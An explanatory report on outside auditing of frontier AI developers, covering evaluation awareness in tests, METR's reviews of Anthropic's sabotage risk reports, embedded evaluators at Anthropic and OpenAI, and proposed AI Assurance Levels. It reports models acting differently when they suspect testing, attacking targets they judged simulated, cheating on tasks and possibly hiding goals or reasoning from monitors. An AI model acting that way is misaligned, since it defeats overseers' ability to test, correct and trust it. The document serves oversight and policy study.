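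Those figures cover only awareness that the model put into words. Anthropic expects that unstated awareness fell too but has no firm evidence of how much. The changes also led several models to take fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, probably because the temptations had become so subtle that the models missed them. Some cues cannot be removed, because a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority.

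Testers can also copy the real product. For tests of cheating on coding tasks, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, then measured how often the simulation was mistaken for real use when the two were compared. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, where a perfect imitation would score 50%. Cheating did not change significantly. Either the models' awareness of being tested had not been suppressing cheating, or the simulation was still unconvincing enough to suppress it. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that runs tests in the real software around a model. For many products only the developer has these materials, so more realistic outside tests depend more on the developer's help.

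Developers can also compare test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI is starting to track the gap between the two. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. Outsiders lack the records needed to repeat the comparison. Another option is to alter the model's internal activity, which requires white-box access. Hobbhahn described an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's spoken awareness of being tested made it misbehave more. This suggests that awareness had been improving its test results, but the intervention may also have changed other things in the model.

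Outsiders can at least give bad results more weight than good ones. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, so Petri is better at finding faults than at ruling them out.

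Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among three reasons why tests of a finished model are not enough. The others are that some of the worst risks arise inside the company before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees.

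## Outside reviewers inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before Apollo called for evaluators to work inside AI companies, METR had reviewed three of Anthropic's safety arguments using evidence the company had not published. METR mostly checked whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions and ran few tests of its own. Brundage and colleagues place reviews like these at AAL-1, the first of their four assurance levels.

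### The 2025 pilot

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic staff drafted a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, then the company's most capable model. Sabotage here means harmful action a model takes on its own that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by weakening safety research or corrupting its successor's training data. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic's safety framework would require a report like this once its models became more capable, and the company wanted to practise writing one and having outsiders check it.

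According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft of the risk report with METR on 20 August and the final version on 26 October, two days before publication. METR received the full text, including the passages Anthropic planned to remove. It also received a draft of an internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 was below the company's threshold for dangerous autonomy. A small METR team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

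METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own assessment would depend on, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability and that METR could read the model's raw reasoning rather than a summary. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. To check those answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

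In its answers to the checklist, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The training errors that Anthropic disclosed for Mythos 5 in June 2026 raised the same concern, that a model might learn to disguise its reasoning.

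METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was low. It accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, and mostly accepted its claims that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. Its main objection was that a model might pursue a bad goal almost automatically, without writing about it, so reading its reasoning would not expose the goal. METR also thought Anthropic had understated how much evaluation awareness could distort its alignment tests.

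An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic addressed many of METR's points, the published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. Bowman and colleagues write that the two reviews led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage might happen, and that the reviews also supported changes to training meant to keep models' reasoning honest and readable. They did not accept every criticism, and thought more time and discussion would have settled some of the disagreements.

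Anthropic removed some technical details about its training methods, the differences between its models, and its internal research. It marked every cut, and METR confirmed that the cuts were small and the stated reasons were fair. Some of the missing details affected METR's judgment, including an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR could not verify that estimate. Anthropic checked the review before publication because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic made no changes.

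METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote a new sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) took three weeks (11 February to 4 March), less than a third of the time spent on the pilot. METR again had the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

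METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, but it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, partly because Anthropic had not analysed in depth how evaluation awareness affected those tests. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different software and checks for the two models.

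In private answers to METR, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete secret side tasks unnoticed had some flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to suspect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 lacked dangerous research ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. In the sabotage report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 thought so. METR pointed out that three had initially said this was likely and two that it was already possible, and that all five changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them.

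METR examined the same survey more closely in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which it worked on from 6 March to 27 April. This time it had the questionnaire and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic disclosed that one of the five respondents had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic's report had counted the missing answer as a "no".

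The questionnaire had other weaknesses. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as 16 who saw almost none. Employees also read in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

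METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of research in the months since its release. In its review of the sabotage report, METR had also given some weight to the model's uneventful first weeks on the market. A reviewer working from the same documents before launch would not have had this post-release evidence and might have had to reject Anthropic's argument.

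| | 2025 pilot | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Opus 4.6 research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of review to publication | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | 6 March to 8 May 2026 |
| Redactions in Anthropic's report | Small passages, all marked | Five passages | None for METR to assess |
| METR's view of the conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
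| Anthropic's control over METR's text | Check for confidential information | Same check, plus a general veto | Same check, plus a general veto |
| Effect of that control | No changes | METR reworded one minor point | No changes |

Anthropic did not use its veto in 2026. The one rewording concealed some information about how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's. Even an unused veto weakens favourable reviews, because readers cannot know whether the company would have allowed an unfavourable one. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if the review never appeared. METR wanted future agreements to limit the company to redactions.

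METR also kept a public record of what its criticism had changed. METR (2026) released separate reviews of the original and revised sabotage reports, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. Anthropic's revisions had removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) did the same for the section on automated research, where it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result.

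### Keeping up with new models

METR's second review of Opus 4.6 did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had developed by then. Reviews that take a month or two can keep pace with releases only if some findings carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic tried to make this possible by stating the conditions under which each sabotage assessment would also cover later models. METR agreed, partly on the basis of redacted information, that Opus 4.1 met the conditions in the 2025 report.

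METR was more doubtful about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5, but METR thought the two differed too much in scale and training for the older model's good behaviour to be strong evidence about the newer one. METR also wanted Anthropic to restore a condition from the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, because another company might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. It also recommended that Anthropic set aside some alignment tests and never adjust a model or its training in response to them, so that the results would be better evidence of a model's general alignment and not just of Anthropic's success in fixing particular problems.

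In a separate pilot, METR assessed AI agents by period rather than by model. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It mainly considers the danger that agents might run inside a company without authorisation. Covering all four developers in the same month makes them easier to compare, and the report also includes models that a company uses internally but has not released. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

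### The developers' case for and against outside checks

In August 2025, the month METR began its first review, the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, set out its position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The paper describes practices among the group's member companies, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gives three reasons to involve outsiders. They can confirm a company's work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, test a model with different methods, and supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biosecurity. Rerunning a test may expose a coding error or show that the result depends on small changes in wording. A conclusion becomes more credible if independent groups reach it by different methods.

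The Forum also cautioned that outside assessments should complement internal ones, not replace them. Thorough assessments take a lot of time and computing power, few people are expert in both AI testing and fields such as biological weapons, and the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Reviews of documents, such as METR's, may also miss how safeguards perform in practice, because they examine the safeguards a company intended to build.

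These difficulties are real, but the shortages of experts and standards are also reasons to train more people and write better standards. The Forum's position on access is harder to defend. It held that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with training data and model weights protected. A company that applies this rule has to decide what an assessor needs before the assessor knows what exists. Anthropic had believed the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning was negligible, so it would have had little reason to offer evidence about it if METR had not asked.

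### Anthropic's offer of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on companies to improve AI models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that others could verify a slowdown. Ball (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei conceded that Anthropic still chooses what to include in the hundreds of pages it publishes about its models.

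Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the terms Amodei offered. Evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

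Anthropic began to put this into practice within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions. But the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that it cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. If so, METR has obtained the change it asked for in the spring.

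Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In October it was in early talks with Hugging Face. SecureBio fills a gap, because METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological weapons sections of Anthropic's February report and acknowledged that it lacked expertise in those fields. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. This condition is sensible, given the evidence that auditors' pay affects their findings.

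Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission, can also demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covered the August 2026 report, noted that the Trust had not yet requested an audit.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access on the day Amodei's essay appeared. In October METR reported that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company changed its practice. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

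Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. It will check four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
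4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, Apollo will have access to selected models (including unreleased ones), training snapshots, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and the researchers who can explain them. It will publish two reports, which will include a list of the questions it could not assess.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see the monitoring records. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

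Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. In the Forum's terms, Goodfire mostly adds expertise to the company's internal work and does little to confirm OpenAI's claims to the public. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

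Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each evaluator the resources it needs for a particular assessment, which is closer to the Forum's minimum-access rule than to an employee's access. An evaluator with an employee's access could check another team's records after finding an unexpected clue, but under OpenAI's terms the evaluator may first have to persuade the company that those records are relevant.

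OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company limit the use of evidence that may exist only in staff members' memories.

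### Objections to working inside the company

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". He expects evaluators with a desk and a badge to go for drinks with the staff, make friends and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

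METR's record is some evidence against this. More than eight months after it began working with Anthropic's staff in a shared channel, it publicly called the company's evidence inadequate and exposed a miscounted survey answer. It also accepted Anthropic's conclusion all three times, although an independent reviewer would do the same if the conclusions were correct. These reviews came before METR's staff moved into Anthropic's offices, so they are weak evidence about the effect of working there every day. A fixed term such as Apollo's four months may limit how attached evaluators become to the company, but it also sends them away just as they begin to understand it.

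Chiodo also argues that documents are of little use without people to explain them. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. The 2025 pilot supports him, since METR tried to check Anthropic's answers with employees but got only one interview. Embedding evaluators makes such conversations much easier, but it also creates the friendships he fears, so the evaluators lose an outsider's distance. Apollo's agreement shows that contact with staff does not guarantee the right to publish what they reveal.

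Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model is not an adequate alternative, because it could not have caught problems such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Still, nobody can examine a model's training or its use inside the company through public access alone.

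Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial rather than technical. Amodei's ban on removing unfavourable findings partly addresses these concerns, as does Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. METR has gone further by commenting on whether the redactions in Anthropic's reports were justified. But companies can stretch a category such as "proprietary". In the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic labelled four redactions as protecting intellectual property, and METR found that one of them contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. A less careful reviewer might have missed this. METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the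 risk, but that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little harm to itself.

The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem. Chiodo says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Six people cannot cover every role at a company of Anthropic's size. Adding SecureBio and Accenture helps, but qualified reviewers are so scarce that both Anthropic and OpenAI turned to METR, which also tests new models and maintains its time-horizon chart.

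Embedded evaluators could avoid some of the problems with artificial tests. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed, which people inside a company can do using records of real use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, is not convinced that reading random samples is enough, because it does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

Even a well-staffed team with full access might change little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. Bogen similarly told Rubio-Licht, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), that evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as common standards, ways to tell people outside the company about failed checks, and a duty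 to fix the problems.

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their current arrangements voluntarily, but both now support requiring embedded evaluators by law. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would compel leading developers to admit such evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the third as embedded evaluators with employee-like access.

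## The proposed AI Assurance Levels

Reviews like METR's and Apollo's differ in length and depth, so readers need a way to tell how much confidence to place in each conclusion. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose.

The proposal appeared with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Brundage co-founded after seven years at OpenAI. AVERI promotes audits and helps write standards for them, but does not plan to sell them. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, writes that no donor supplies most of the money, and that Amazon, Anthropic, Google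 DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance against AI risks and has a commercial interest in audits.

In Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, Brundage makes the case for auditing whole organisations instead of single models. The January proposal lists four ways in which an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company:

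- The company may run a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal version with fewer safeguards.
- It may change the model's filters or tools after the test.
- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together.
- It may protect its public product well and its model weights badly.

An assurance level describes the auditor's confidence in its findings, not the company's safety, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

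### The four levels

Auditors at each level also get the access that the lower levels provide. A safety case, which first appears at AAL-2, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box, with the model's reasoning and the option to switch filters off; organisation chart and written statements from the company | Grey-box; samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, full safety cases | White-box; training data; any system, record or relevant employee | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections of sites |
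| Methods | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | Rerunning some of the company's tests; heavier attacks; matching the tested model to the released one; interviews across departments | Automated monitoring of models and computing; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them | Hardware checks; several independent audit teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
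| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | The auditors reproduced the company's ability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
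| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; secret systems; sophisticated fraud | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware | Entirely new ways to cheat; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
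| Feasible, as forecast in January 2026 | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They draw on arms control for AAL-4, which could support an agreement in which each side might expect the other to cheat, such as one between the United States and China.

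### Why the lower levels miss deception

Financial auditors distinguish unintentional error from fraud, and Brundage and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. The auditor may notice inconsistencies in the documents if an employee forgets to mention a failed test, but an employee who wants to hide the failure can make the documents agree.

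AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, which makes it harder for a company to lie to them. But they examine samples, and assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. A company with a secret model could answer every question about its other models truthfully, and the auditors would find no sign of the secret one in their sample.

To find undisclosed activity, auditors need a total, such as the company's computing capacity, to compare with what it has disclosed. Suppose a company's chips can supply three million chip-days of work in a month, while its records of training and customer use account for 2.6 million. The remaining 400,000 could be idle time or an undisclosed training run. AAL-3 auditors could investigate the gap because they would have detailed computing records and could question anyone relevant. They would still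 depend on the records being genuine, which is why AAL-4 adds checks on the hardware. Accounting for computing is technically hard, and auditors at the lower levels would probably have to trust the company's figures.

### One claim at AAL-1 and AAL-2

Suppose a company claims, "We followed our release rules for this model." Its rules require staff to test the final version for dangerous abilities, a safety officer to approve the results before launch, and filters to stay on for all public users.

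At AAL-1, the auditor receives the rules, an organisation chart and a written statement that the officer gave approval. The auditor interviews the officer, reads the test summary and checks through the developer interface that the filters block a set of harmful requests. If all of this is consistent, the auditor can report finding no obvious breach. But the auditor would have no independent evidence of whether the officer approved the launch before the last results arrived, or whether staff tested an earlier snapshot.

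An AAL-2 auditor can look for both problems. The release checklist and decision records should show when the officer approved the launch and which results were ready by then. The auditor can also interview safety and product staff to learn whether the approval was a real decision or a formality after the company had announced the date. The auditor reruns some of the tests and compares statistical patterns in the models' outputs to check that the company is selling the version it tested. If the company kept honest records, the auditor can then say whether it followed its rules for this release.

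Even a little extra access can change a finding, as it did when METR obtained the details of Anthropic's staff survey.

More access would not necessarily settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics interpreted a rule in the same safety framework differently. Internal records could show how OpenAI's staff interpreted the rule before the launch and whether they changed their interpretation afterwards, but somebody would still have to decide what the rule meant.

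### When conclusions lapse

Under the proposal, a certificate's conditions would cover the model version, safety settings and type of deployment, and would define which changes require a new review. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until the review is complete. A certificate could also expire on a set date. Similarly, a company in aviation has to apply for an amendment to its approval if it makes changes that mean it no longer meets the approval's requirements.

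An auditor might have certified in June that Claude Fable 5's biology filters stopped novices from getting help with weapons. When Anthropic loosened those filters on 7 August, the certificate would have gone into review. A separate finding that the company kept good decision records could have remained valid, because the filter change did not affect it.

The regular in-depth reviews would cover governance, safety culture, security and incident response. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a separate review. Between reviews, software would monitor the model's behaviour and settings and alert the auditors if either moved outside certified limits. A lead auditor would combine the results.

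Most of this is unavailable at AAL-1, where an auditor visits once and the conclusion soon goes out of date. AAL-2 includes some monitoring, but Brundage and colleagues describe automatic certificate downgrades only for AAL-3. The companies that buy the cheapest audits would therefore get the least protection against outdated findings.

Nobody has yet agreed how big a change to a model has to be before its certificate needs review. Financial auditors have thresholds for which differences matter, but a small edit to a model's instructions can affect its behaviour more than a large software update. A low threshold would put certificates under review almost constantly, while a high one would let a series of small changes accumulate unnoticed.

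### Cost estimates and pilots

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They attach "very high uncertainty" to all these estimates. They expect automation to reduce some of the costs, but auditors may need to spend more on computing as the risks grow.

METR's spending on one investigation suggests that the AAL-1 cost range could be too low for some work. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on access to AI models while investigating the attack on Hugging Face. METR used these models to read about 1,300 transcripts left by the agents involved, many of them millions of tokens long. This was an investigation of one incident, not an AAL-1 audit, but model access alone cost as much as a typical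 AAL-1 audit is supposed to cost in total. METR also remained unsure whether the models had described the agents' behaviour accurately, so automation may save labour without removing the need for human checks.

AVERI's own audit pilots were still being planned when it launched. Brundage wrote that the aim was to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", meaning to show that such audits can work before anyone attempts many of them. AVERI has also been developing tools for auditors. Sean McGregor, an AVERI researcher, created BenchRisk, which assesses the quality of AI tests. An auditor could apply it to a company's private tests and publish a verdict on them without revealing the questions.

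Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in protecting trade secrets and auditors standardised their methods. METR's arrangement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI came a few months later than forecast, but provide much of the access AAL-2 requires. Apollo's four claims all concern models that might work against the company, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also cover governance and security more broadly.

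Progress towards the upper levels depends on technology as well as consent. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. By then, OpenMined's software, which hides an evaluator's tests from the developer and the developer's model from the evaluator, had run in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside commercial use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a company's weights or infrastructure. They considered physical sensors, repeating parts of a computation, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data.

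### Reviews of compliance with a safety framework

A company could start with a much narrower review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. A separate "adequacy review" would judge whether the framework is good enough.

They describe three versions. They favour the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) as reviewers. These firms are used to handling secrets and checking compliance but know little about advanced AI.

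| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal reports, process records and staff interviews | Also monitoring systems, logs and the models themselves |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
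| If the company fails | No delays | Certain work waits until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain work waits until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would give the public almost no assurance. Board minutes may show that directors adopted a rule, but they rarely show whether engineers follow it. The company could also schedule the review for a month when it expected to pass. The comprehensive version uses evidence similar to AAL-2's to answer a narrower question.

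Even an annual review would be slow for this industry, because a reviewer might have to reconstruct decisions about several models at once. Reviews tied to each release would catch problems while the company could still act on them. Homewood and colleagues expect companies to resist these reviews because they could delay a launch.

Many safety frameworks are also too vague to check. OpenAI's first framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative". Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each commitment into specific controls. If a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after release, for instance, the reviewer could ask three yes-or-no questions: whether the company has named two people to monitor the case, whether it reviews possible threats every quarter, and whether it meets to discuss the case after each release.

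In 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both committed to reviews of this kind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on outside review of the company's risk reports, and in April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Reviewing a risk report, as METR did, is different, because a company could pass that review despite skipping a required approval, or obey every rule and still underestimate the risk.

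### Box-ticking and missing standards

Specific controls make compliance easier to measure but also easier to fake. For example, two named employees can monitor a safety case and attend every meeting, yet miss the same mistake each time. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and want fixed goals with flexible methods. Under their proposal, auditors could change the scope of an audit when they found something unexpected, and would attack safeguards as well as read about them.

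That flexibility depends on auditors having good judgment, and the field has few agreed standards to guide them. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to a bill requiring audits because it did not define an audit method or a way to certify auditors. Krywko also wrote in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous AI audit. Evaluators do have AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's checklist for independence, access and transparency. AVERI helped to found the forum, and Brundage, who calls AEF-1 a "bronze standard", wants AVERI to help develop a more demanding one.

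A company's paperwork may also be complete even if its staff no longer understand their own systems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe the scope of audits at AAL-2 and above as the broadest proposed so far, but point out that these audits do not test whether staff understand the systems. They cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. In their proposed audits, the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an auditor without help from AI, as in a thesis defence. If nobody on the team understands a key part, work on it stops until somebody does. Hadfield is also an adviser to AVERI.

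### False comfort

A weak audit can do harm if it persuades customers or officials to stop asking questions. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, but they still call it one. A company could advertise that it had "passed an independent safety audit", and few customers would know that the auditor had spent three weeks with a single model. The proposal requires every report to state its assurance level, scope and exclusions, but this helps only people who read those details.

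Staff can also mislead auditors without anyone planning a fraud. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change, or would profit from a successful launch. Anonymous surveys and private interviews would help, but an AAL-1 auditor mostly meets the key staff the company has named.

Brundage and colleagues propose a partial remedy for missing evidence. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors already can. This works only when the auditor knows the evidence exists.

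### Scarce auditors and the cost of access

AI companies often hire the few people qualified to audit them. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could combine accountants, security testers, academics and staff from AI safety non-profits. Accreditation and training could widen the pool of auditors, but earning a credential will not give someone experience with the newest models.

Independence rules further reduce the pool of eligible auditors. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that audited only leading AI developers, all paying equally, would need at least seven clients to stay within a 15% limit and ten to stay within a 10% limit. The Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI may need a higher limit unless audit firms also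 earn money from other work.

Besides paying fees, developers need managers and lawyers to find documents, prepare staff and supervise access. Some of this work is the same for a small company as for a large one. Outsiders can also leak or steal what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They think monitored devices, limited permissions and document rooms can reduce the danger, and that a good reviewer may find security flaws the company had missed.

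A voluntary system puts these burdens on the companies that accept audits, while their competitors save the money. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers, investors and large customers will reward audited companies, and want governments to require audits for AI they buy for uses such as health and defence. A developer that doesn't sell to such customers would face less pressure to be audited.

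### What follows from a bad result

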